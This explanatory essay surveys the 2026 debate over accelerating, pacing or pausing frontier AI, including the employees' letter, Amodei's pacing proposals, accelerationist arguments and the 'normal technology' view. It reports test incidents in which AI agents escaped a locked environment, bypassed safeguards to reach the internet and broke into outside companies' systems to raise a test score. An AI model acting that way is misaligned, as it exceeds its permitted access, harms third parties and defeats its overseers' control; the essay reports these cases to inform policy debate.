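# Whether to accelerate, pace or pause the development of frontier AI

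## What is being argued over, and how the argument began

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. People disagree about how fast that work should go. Some want the strongest systems built as soon as possible, others want them built at a limited pace and under safeguards, and others want nobody to build them for now. A fourth group doubts that the pace matters so much, because they see AI as a technology like electricity or the car. For some years, the companies that build frontier AI were mostly on one side of this dispute and their critics on the other. But in July 2026, more than a thousand employees of those companies asked the US government to help prepare ways to slow down, and on 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, each published proposals for limits on their own technology.

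### Five terms

The frontier shifts as developers release better models. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is at the frontier, but GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in the spring of 2023, no longer is. Staying at the frontier takes *compute*, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run models. Compute matters to the dispute because it is bulky and expensive, so a government that wanted to limit AI could find it more easily than an algorithm.

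*Alignment* is the work of making a model pursue the goals its developers intend. A failure of alignment set off much of the argument of 2026. OpenAI had given a cybersecurity test to some of its agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents escaped their locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to try to score higher.

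*Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It would outdo the best chemist at chemistry and the best lawyer at law. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) treats superintelligence as something that does not exist yet.

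*Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the research that produces its own successors. It can be partial or full. In June 2026 Anthropic published research arguing that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code added to its codebase (Beatrice Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). That is a partial case, because people still directed the work. Self-improvement is full when a model designs and trains the next one without any human involvement. The fear is that each generation would then build its successor faster than people could, and that any fault in its goals would pass to later models before anyone noticed.

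### What "slowing down" can mean

People use the phrase for at least five different acts, and somebody who favours one of them may strongly oppose another.

The mildest is delaying a release, which means the company keeps a model it has already built from the public. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had probably lost a good part of a lead of several months as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on the company. (A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability.) Delaying a release keeps the model away from outside hackers but does not by itself stop the company's own researchers from using it to build the next one.

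Delaying a training run slows development at an earlier stage. On 30 November Anthropic said that it had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and costly first stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Customers notice when a product doesn't appear, but nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, which is Tech Trenches' main complaint.

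A broader approach is to limit the growth of capabilities across every model a company builds. A law could ration the compute that developers spend on making models stronger, or it could set capability thresholds at which a developer must show stronger safeguards before going on. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei prefers thresholds and would have a qualified agency set them. He also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. This kind of slowdown is now called *pacing*, which *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

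Under a training halt, nobody may train a model beyond a stated size or capability, whatever safeguards they offer. A temporary halt is a pause, while a halt that has no fixed end and lifts only when stated conditions are met is a ban. A company can also temporarily halt its own work. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them bypassed safeguards to reach the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

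The last and most drastic measure is to stop making the chips used to train models. Existing chips would keep working, so developers would feel the effect gradually as they found no new ones to buy. It would also reach well beyond frontier AI, since hospitals and banks run ordinary AI on similar chips. Export controls, which Amodei supports, restrict who may buy the chips but not how many are made.

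### The four positions

The industry's best-known opponents of a coordinated slowdown would leave the pace of AI development to each company. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, believes market forces are enough and no new laws are needed, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg believes each company already has the incentive to train its models safely and faces "significant liability" if it fails. This puts both men near the accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible with few new legal limits, though neither quite says that speed is good in itself. Zuckerberg's argument depends on liability and incentives working, so a serious accident that neither had prevented would count against it.

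Those who see AI as an ordinary technology expect it to spread through the economy over decades, with companies, courts and regulators adapting as it goes. Their confidence depends on that slow pace, so their view would be hard to defend if new abilities had large effects within months, before institutions could respond.

Supporters of pacing think that safety depends on how AI is built, and that developers can build it safely if they take the time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Better safety methods would lead supporters of pacing to favor less restraint. The Chinese edition of the UA.News article, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, describes OpenAI's version as a ceiling on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, which could rise as those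 methods improve.

Advocates of a pause or ban do not accept that present methods can make such systems safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence until it can proceed safely. It argues that a halt is the only acceptable response to the danger of misaligned AI taking over, and that people who do not share that fear might still want a halt for other reasons, such as preventing mass unemployment.

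| Position | What it would permit | Who would decide | What would change its holders' minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build as fast as possible | Training and release at whatever speed companies choose, with few new laws | Each company, answering to its customers and the courts | A serious harm that markets and liability had failed to prevent |
| Treat AI as an ordinary technology | Continued development, with rules for particular uses such as medicine or hiring | Existing regulators and courts | Evidence that AI changes the world faster than institutions can adapt |
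| Build with safeguards and at a limited pace | Each stronger model, once its safeguards match its abilities | Companies at first, then a specialist agency under national law, then governments by agreement | Towards stopping: evidence that nobody can build AI safely. Towards speed: safety methods that catch up |
| Pause or ban | Use of existing models, but no training beyond a stated capability or size | Governments, by international agreement | Broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and (for a ban on superintelligence) strong public support |

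Some people fit more than one of these rows. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, founded a frontier company, xAI, and endorsed pacing in 2026. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomes deliberate pacing but also wants companies to "accelerate and spread the benefits of AI" (quoted in White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). A person can consistently want slower frontier development and a faster spread of the models that already exist. "Responsible acceleration" usually refers to the third position. People who use the phrase mean that development should continue, and quickly by the standards of most industries, but under safeguards that supporters of the first position would leave to each company's judgement.

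The most heated disagreement is between those who want to pace development and those who want to pause it. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants a full stop, had compared the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to about 50. After the 14-day rule appeared, Häggström (2026) revised that speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He and Amodei disagree about whether any speed is safe, so a longer waiting period would not settle their dispute.

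### From the pause letter to November 2026

- **March 2023.** An open letter called for a six-month pause in the development of frontier models, with Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among its signers, as Gizmodo recalls.
- **May 2023.** Leaders of AI companies, most of whom had stayed away from the pause letter, signed a one-sentence statement that named extinction as a risk but called for no restrictions.
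- **October 2025.** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support, in the wording that *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* preserves.
- **June 2026.** Amodei complained in an essay that policy lags far behind AI, and asked for mandatory testing of models for the gravest risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).
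- **21 July 2026.** OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face.
- **28 July 2026.** Employees of frontier companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier".
- **12 September 2026.** Amodei proposed a three-step plan for pacing, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind voiced support.
- **14 September 2026.** White reported China's first public answer, in which a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused US organisations of "fearmongering".
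- **Late September 2026.** A voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence endorsed steps similar to those Anthropic had taken on outside evaluators, by Amodei's account.
- **19 November 2026.** Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange, which gave critics a commercial motive to point to.
- **30 November 2026.** Anthropic announced its training delay and an outline for federal legislation, and OpenAI proposed its limits on superintelligence.

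### The employees' letter

"Pacing the Frontier" is an open letter of only a few sentences. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces it in full in his blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signers say that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that this isn't guaranteed. They report that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and they see a real risk that capabilities will then advance faster than anyone can understand or control them. They say society may therefore need "the option to buy time". But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier together. So they ask the US government to support international work on the technology and governance needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

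The signers did not ask anyone to slow down now, or specify the tools or the conditions under which a government should use them. This is a large part of why so many people could sign. The Decoder, a technology news site, observes that the signers disagree with one another, and their published comments show this. Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI signer, Vie McCoy, assured accelerationist followers that the pause would not last forever.

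The number of signatures grew into early August. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the evening of 28 July, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134, of which 267 are anonymous. Of the total, 533 are from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Thezvi gives 1,224 a day later, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes 1,324 in early August. Based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, the signers on the first evening made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The last figure is probably too high, because the list puts all Google staff together and some of those signers work in other divisions.

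About 4 per cent of the workforce is a small share, but the views of the other 96 per cent are unclear, since many may not have seen the letter by then. The seniority of the signers is more striking. Amodei signed with several of Anthropic's co-founders, including Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. xAI was notably absent from the list.

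Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the letter as companies. Anthropic tied its support to its own June research on recursive self-improvement. OpenAI said that AI might someday accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. The letter suggests that people at rival companies, including some who run them, would accept a joint slowdown that none of them wants to begin alone. It was hardly a staff revolt against management, since nearly half the first day's signatures came from Anthropic, including its chief executive's.

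Outsiders disagreed about its worth. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined the reasoning and found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. It found much less understanding of how far automation would speed up AI or how dangerous that would be, but still judged that some government preparation was warranted. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing critic of the race to superintelligence, welcomed the warning that automated AI research could outrun human control and the admission that society might need to buy time. He thought much of the rest was too soft. He argued that security measures and oversight would be futile once self-improvement had begun in earnest, and that by listing them as uses for the extra time, the signers made the problem look more ordinary than it is.

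Less than seven weeks later, Amodei used the letter's title for his own plan. The signers had not called for a change in the current speed of development, but he wrote that the industry "must slow the pace" at which it improves its models.

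## The case for building AI as fast as possible

Three years before Amodei called for a slowdown, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who helped write an early web browser, argued that developing and spreading AI is a "moral obligation". In *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his firm a16z published in June 2023, he reasoned that intelligence improves nearly every outcome social scientists measure, from income to health, and that AI will add to human intelligence. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, he wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that it "is a form of murder" to let people die whom AI could have saved (Andreessen, 2023).

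Writers who call themselves effective accelerationists, or e/acc, make the case more abstractly. Their movement began on Twitter in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Two of its founders, writing under the pseudonyms Jezos and bayeslord, base their argument on physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They hold that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy, that life and intelligence are such arrangements, and that markets are also a kind of intelligence. They conclude that people should help this process along and follow the "will of the universe". They profess no particular allegiance to biological life.

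A contributor to the forum thread *What are some good critiques of e/acc* objects that nothing becomes good merely because the universe tends towards it. One reader of Beff's notes made the same point with the example of a doctor who refuses to treat a cancer because the patient's nutrients should return to the ecosystem. The objection is sound, and setting the physics aside leaves a claim about markets. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* thinks the real disagreement is over whether markets will keep AI aligned by themselves.

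Without the physics, the accelerationist case has four premises:

1. The benefits of AI are so large that every year of delay costs lives.
2. People find and fix the dangers of a technology best by building and using it.
3. Any body strong enough to stop AI would itself hold dangerous power.
4. Rules written for the leading firms end up protecting those firms from competitors.

Andreessen adds that China would win if America slowed down. The last two premises are objections to particular ways of slowing down, so someone who thinks AI is very dangerous could accept both.

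### Wanting speed and doubting the danger

Some opponents of the proposals of September and November 2026, such as Andreessen and the e/acc writers, want speed for its own sake, but others do not. Among the heads of large companies, Jensen Huang of Nvidia comes closest to their view. In September he called for AI to be developed "as fast as we can", according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026). He put the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero. Yet Dina's *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (2026) points out that a few weeks earlier he had said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control.

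Huang, whose company sells AI chips, seems to want AI developed quickly but released carefully. He told Congress in December that AI models should come with "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*. The day before a Senate hearing that week, he again argued against slowing down, while acknowledging that AI can do harm (dpa-AFX's *Huang lässt sich unangekündigt bei Nvidia-Konferenz blicken* (2026)).

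David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, opposes a government approval process and a general pause, during which he expects China to race ahead, but he doesn't object to companies slowing down on their own. In May 2025 he called loss of control and mass unemployment legitimate worries, but said that Anthropic had hyped them beyond the evidence, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), a partisan article that supports him. When Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for pacing, Sacks told them to "go ahead" and slow their own models (Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate*). On television he said, "If you can't control it, then don't do it" (Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*). Zuckerberg would also leave the pace to each company. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, says that alignment can become "the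 gating factor for scaling", so Meta might choose to slow down.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). The investor Michael Burry questions whether today's AI counts as general intelligence and suspects that talk of danger is useful "hype & puffery" before a stock market listing (Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*). If they are right, a slowdown is unnecessary, but racing to build bigger models of the same kind won't deliver the benefits Andreessen promises either. Their doubts are therefore not a reason to accelerate.

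### What AI has done for science

In May 2026 the podcaster Joe Rogan asked Andreessen to make the case for AI to his listeners. According to Spider's Web's *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026), Andreessen described AI as a kind of alchemy that turns sand into thought, but gave no example of anything it had improved for anyone. Some good examples were available by the autumn.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). They included solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, at an average of three hours of computing per question, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #189*. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without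 such a check could contain errors, so the number of established theorems is unknown and may be lower than 722.

A larger claim followed in November. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. Anthropic used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Nobody would read a proof of the original length, so confidence in it depends on the checking software and on mathematicians agreeing that the statement the software checked is the Riemann Hypothesis.

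The evidence from biology is weaker. In September Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, according to Reuters. The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If that account is right, Claude may still have brought the result forward, but only by shortening the work that remained after years of human laboratory research.

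These results give good support to the claim that frontier models can speed up research, but they do not yet show that delay causes deaths. Answers are easier to check in mathematics than in any other field, and a theorem does not itself cure patients. A new medicine has to pass through laboratories, factories and trials on people, and a faster model shortens only some of those stages. A delay would also do less harm than Andreessen's language suggests, because hospitals and scientists could keep using existing models and would lose only what the next model could have added in the meantime. That loss could still be large, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to calculate the trade-off. But calling delay "murder" assumes that the next model would save more people than it harmed, which is the point in dispute.

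Andreessen also counts jobs among the benefits. He argues that automation lowers prices, leaving people with money to spend on other things, which creates new work. In April 2026 he called stories of AI job losses "all fake" and predicted a "massive jobs boom". Common Dreams' *Big Tech GOP Donor Marc Andreessen Claims AI Better Than Human Workers*, a hostile account, contrasts these claims with 8,000 job cuts at Meta and cuts of about 17 per cent at the software company Intuit. "All fake" is an overstatement, since companies themselves have attributed some recent layoffs to AI, but layoffs at two companies cannot refute a claim about the whole economy.

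### Finding dangers by building

Accelerationists acknowledge that AI can do harm. Andreessen accepts that it will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He would enforce existing laws against what they do and use AI to defend against hackers and biological attacks. More generally, he prefers testing ideas in practice to predicting their effects from theory.

The e/acc writers give this preference a mathematical form. They cite Fisher's theorem from evolutionary biology. As they state it, a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. More variety therefore means faster adaptation, and they say regulation suppresses variety. But natural selection works by killing off unfit variants, and a population can survive that only if no single variant can destroy the rest along with itself.

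Evidence from 2026 supports part of the premise. Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, according to Freedom Bunker (2026). Researchers might have predicted such failures, but they could not have measured how often the failures happen without first building the models.

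The same record shows how slowly companies can learn. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, so other developers could learn nothing from it for four months. Huang trusts the market to reject bad products, but these break-ins happened during testing, before customers could reject the model.

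The incidents also weaken Andreessen's 2023 argument that AI has no goals because it isn't alive, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems to get a better test score, and people can find that worrying without believing the agents were alive. But this doesn't show that a future system would try to kill people. Andreessen's best question, how anyone would know that they were getting into a danger zone, is still a good one. Capability thresholds are an attempt at an answer, but developers and regulators would have to agree on them to settle the argument.

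The main weakness of the premise is that trial and error works only if people can recover from the errors. So far they have recovered. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents. But Amodei warns that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could build a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that controls much of the internet. Some smaller mistakes are already irreversible. For example, a company cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once thieves have copied them. And if a system were good enough at hiding its faults, its makers would not notice the error.

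An accelerationist can reply that a halt only postpones the first trial, and that small failures give warning of large ones. This is a fair argument against stopping altogether but a poor one for maximum speed, because developers can only use a warning if they have time to study it before building the next model.

### Nuclear power and drug approval

Andreessen's favourite example of the harm caution can do is nuclear power. He blames its stagnation on the Precautionary Principle, the idea that people should hold back a risky activity until it is shown to be safe. He calls the result perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime.

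Holding back AI could cause deaths that go largely unnoticed, as holding back nuclear power did. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) estimated that nuclear plants had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels. More plants replacing fossil fuels would therefore have prevented more deaths, though nobody can identify the people who would have been saved. Deaths from coal smoke also get far less news coverage than reactor accidents.

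Stricter safety rules raised the cost of American reactors, but utilities also cancelled orders because interest rates had risen and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast. France quickly built one of the world's largest fleets through a state-owned utility and a central plan, which counts against the manifesto's claim that central planning is doomed to fail. Nuclear power's good safety record comes from plants with licences, inspectors and, mostly, thick containment buildings, so it does not show how safe the plants would have been without them. An AI agent can also act on computers anywhere it can reach, unlike a damaged reactor, which stays in one place.

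Sacks prefers to compare AI with drugs. In August 2026 he called the proposed testing body a "DMV for AI", after the American driving-licence offices known for long queues, and said that the regulators of medicines and aircraft take years to approve anything new. Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market fell by more than half after a 1962 law required proof that they worked. Other economists dispute how much of the fall was due to the law. But officials do have an incentive to delay approval, because they face public anger if they approve a harmful drug, while patients who die waiting for a good one rarely know about the delay.

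An AI agency would face the same incentive as a drug regulator, but with less reliable tests. A drug trial compares patients who took the medicine with patients who did not. No test can yet show as clearly that an AI model is safe, so an agency might delay harmless models and still approve a dangerous one.

The other side of the comparison is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mainly in countries that had allowed its sale. An American reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the US market because she wanted better evidence. Even so, doctors could stop prescribing it once they knew of the harm. A drug mostly harms the people who take it or, in this case, their children, but an AI system can harm people who never used it. That argues for more care with AI than with drugs. Amodei has not asked for a wait of years, but the agency could extend the waiting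 period he proposes, and Sacks can reasonably ask how often it would.

### The power to stop AI

Andreessen thinks AI is too easy to build for anyone to stop it by ordinary means. Because AI is mathematics and code, he argues, a government would have to watch every computer and seize unauthorised chips to prevent it, and by then "we would not have a society left to protect". Jezos and bayeslord add that central control fails badly when the people at the top are corrupt, because everyone below them depends on their decisions.

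Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made a sharper version of this argument against Amodei's November essay. In Freedom Bunker's summary, he objects that Amodei spends pages on how to align AI and none on how to align the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. Officials who can stop training can also choose who may train. They could punish a company that displeased them, or leave a government's own secret project as the only one still running.

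Andreessen exaggerates how much surveillance this would take, at least for now. Training a frontier model requires enormous data centres, which inspectors could monitor without checking people's laptops. His objection grows stronger the longer a halt lasts, because as chips improve and training methods become more efficient, smaller machines could train equally capable models and inspectors would have to look in more places. On one index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, is already only 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. His objection is therefore stronger against a long ban than against a waiting period for a few large companies.

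Leaving the companies alone would not prevent concentrated power either. Altman describes a "narrow middle path" between losing control to AI and letting one company, person or country gather too much power. Andreessen argues that competition will prevent the second outcome, because the owner of a technology earns most by selling it to everybody. Huang similarly asks for open models, so that the freedom to build with AI is "not limited to a handful of companies". But Anthropic and OpenAI are reportedly keeping back models far more capable than any they sell because they consider them too dangerous to release, so the wish for more customers has not given everyone access to the strongest systems.

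Democracies give officials dangerous powers, such as the power to close a bank or ground an airline's planes, and use courts and legislation to limit those powers. Le Pogam is right that anyone who proposes a new power should explain how it would be limited.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Andreessen explains it using American Prohibition, which Baptists supported because they thought drinking was wrong and bootleggers supported because they sold illegal alcohol. He says the bootleggers usually win. He also says that reformers wanted to end "too big to fail" banks after the 2008 financial crisis, and that the same banks are now much larger. He would apply the lesson to his own side of the industry too, letting big AI companies build as aggressively as they like but denying them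 a "government-protect cartel", as buchman.co.il's *Why AI Will Save the World*, a set of excerpts from his essay, words it.

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic answers that the laws it has supported contain exemptions for smaller developers. This is a good answer for start-ups with no frontier model, but a weaker one for a company about to build one, which would face the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious rival.

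Critics of Anthropic disagree about how the scheme is meant to work. Burry says that it wants to slow the rivals who are catching up. One commentator on the November essay said instead that Anthropic had fallen behind and wanted everyone else to wait. Amodei's waiting period would be a heavy burden on the leading developer, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and 90 days could use up most of a lead. If rules count as evidence of capture whether they burden small firms or exempt them, the charge does not depend on what the rules contain.

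What the companies ask for in private is better evidence. In the autumn of 2026 somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Mowshowitz's *AI #191* describes it as similar to the FRONTIER Act, an existing proposal, but weaker. The leak suggests that Anthropic wanted lighter duties than its public statements implied. Sacks was pointing to the same gap when he contrasted Amodei's "high-minded words" with the work of his lobbyists. Mowshowitz, who is no accelerationist, called the affair troubling even after Amodei had explained himself. It is less clear that Anthropic wanted a barrier against competitors, since a weaker law is usually easier for them to meet as well.

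The clearest risk of capture lies in who would run the system. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body that would probably need industry money to hire good people and pay for testing, Huamani reports. Under Andreessen's theory, a regulator that depends on companies for its budget and experts is at risk of capture, and public funding would remove part of the problem. Opponents of regulation have interests too. Nvidia earns more when companies train more models, and a16z invests in start-ups that new rules might burden. None of these motives is evidence of whether the danger is real, and Andreessen himself says the arguments deserve an answer on their merits.

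In September Sacks said that OpenAI and Anthropic would earn goodwill if they slowed down without demanding regulation in return. If they did not, he said, everyone would know that the campaign had been "another bid for regulatory capture". Amodei's November essay paired Anthropic's own delay with a request that Congress bind its competitors, and Sacks replied that the capture "could not be more obvious".

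## The case for treating AI as an ordinary technology

Andreessen and Amodei disagree about how fast companies should build the next models, but both believe the choice matters enormously. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that it does. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do it. "Normal" here means that AI's effects depend on how people and institutions adopt it, so a better model changes little by itself. If they are right, racing to the next model speeds up the benefits less than accelerationists hope, and a pause prevents less harm than its advocates hope.

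### Why a better model is not enough

The essay separates three stages. *Invention* produces a new method or capability, *innovation* turns it into a product, and *diffusion* happens as people adopt the product and rearrange their work around it. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, use programming as an example. Large language models were the invention, AI code editors were a product, and people making simple apps for themselves were early adopters.

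Good AI products take longest to develop where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars collected better data, but this took more than twenty years because nobody could let unreliable cars learn freely on public roads. Office work presents milder obstacles, since much of what an organisation knows is not written down and privacy rules limit what it can share with an AI company. We can learn little about these obstacles from exam results. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, but much of a lawyer's work requires judgements that have no single right answer.

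Diffusion is slower still. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. The gains came once factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. In Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says he expects AI's effects to take "decades, not months or years".

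One objection is that AI can spread faster than earlier technologies because anyone with a phone can try a new model on the day it appears. Two years after the first mass-market product, 40 per cent of US adults had used generative AI, whereas personal computers had reached 20 per cent after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as an adopter, and that a computer cost far more. These are good reasons not to treat the figures as proof of fast adoption, but the figures don't show that adoption is slow either.

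### Effects on jobs and software

In May 2026 the American economy looked much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. That month the two men published *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). According to the reply, Thompson accepted on these grounds that AI was changing the labour market slowly. Figures for a whole economy can hide losses in small occupations, and the 2025 essay itself mentions substantial losses among copywriters and translators. The figures also don't measure adoption directly, since firms could be using AI widely without much effect yet.

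Software development is a more direct test. In a note from autumn 2026, Narayanan recalls that a year earlier, many people expected that once AI could write nearly all the code, output would explode and engineers would become obsolete. He says many companies have since roughly reached that point, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off.

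Narayanan's account is plausible, though he has a theory to defend. Once code is easy to produce, someone still has to decide what to build, test it and find people who want it. The pattern may not hold in a field where the step that became easy was the main obstacle. All this evidence also concerns benefits, which mostly depend on willing customers.

### Resilience instead of limits on who may build

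Thompson is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons than about jobs, and thinks unexpected abilities in new models could justify stopping companies from selling them. In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that slow adoption offers no protection against criminals, because an attacker doesn't have to retrain a workforce. Their safety argument depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

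Narayanan and Kapoor call this preparation *resilience*, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When worms began to spread through the early internet, software companies paid outsiders to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and fixed bugs faster. People did not respond by restricting access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor want to help schools, hospitals and power grids strengthen their defenses in similar ways, since many cannot defend themselves. To protect against biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic biology products and track dangerous materials, measures that help whether or not the attacker used AI. They would also require developers to report incidents and give whistleblowers legal protection.

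"AI as Normal Technology" opposes licences for building powerful models and bans on open models, whose weights anyone can download. It argues that controls on nuclear weapons work in part because a bomb needs enriched uranium, whereas the techniques for building AI are widely known and rivals can match the leading models within months. Like Andreessen's objection to a halt, this argument grows stronger as training becomes cheaper. The paper also warns that if everybody relied on a few permitted models, one flaw could expose all their users, as happened when worms attacked Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. It recalls that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

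The comparison with uranium is hasty because frontier training still needs enormous data centres. The point about months is stronger, but a few months can help if defenders use them to repair their systems. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that testing models before release could give defenders more time, which is also one of the arguments for pacing.

They judge how "extraordinary" a government measure is by whether it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who did not cause them, or bypasses the normal process of government. By this standard, Amodei's proposed legislation looks fairly ordinary because it would go through Congress and the companies it would bind include those whose agents broke into other firms' systems.

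Resilience also requires a lot of work from governments. Agencies have to cooperate, legislators have to find money, and thousands of hospitals and small firms have to act on what they are told. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US federal government is not known for doing this well and has a poor record so far. If new AI abilities arrive in months and defences take years, their own account gives a reason to slow the development of new models.

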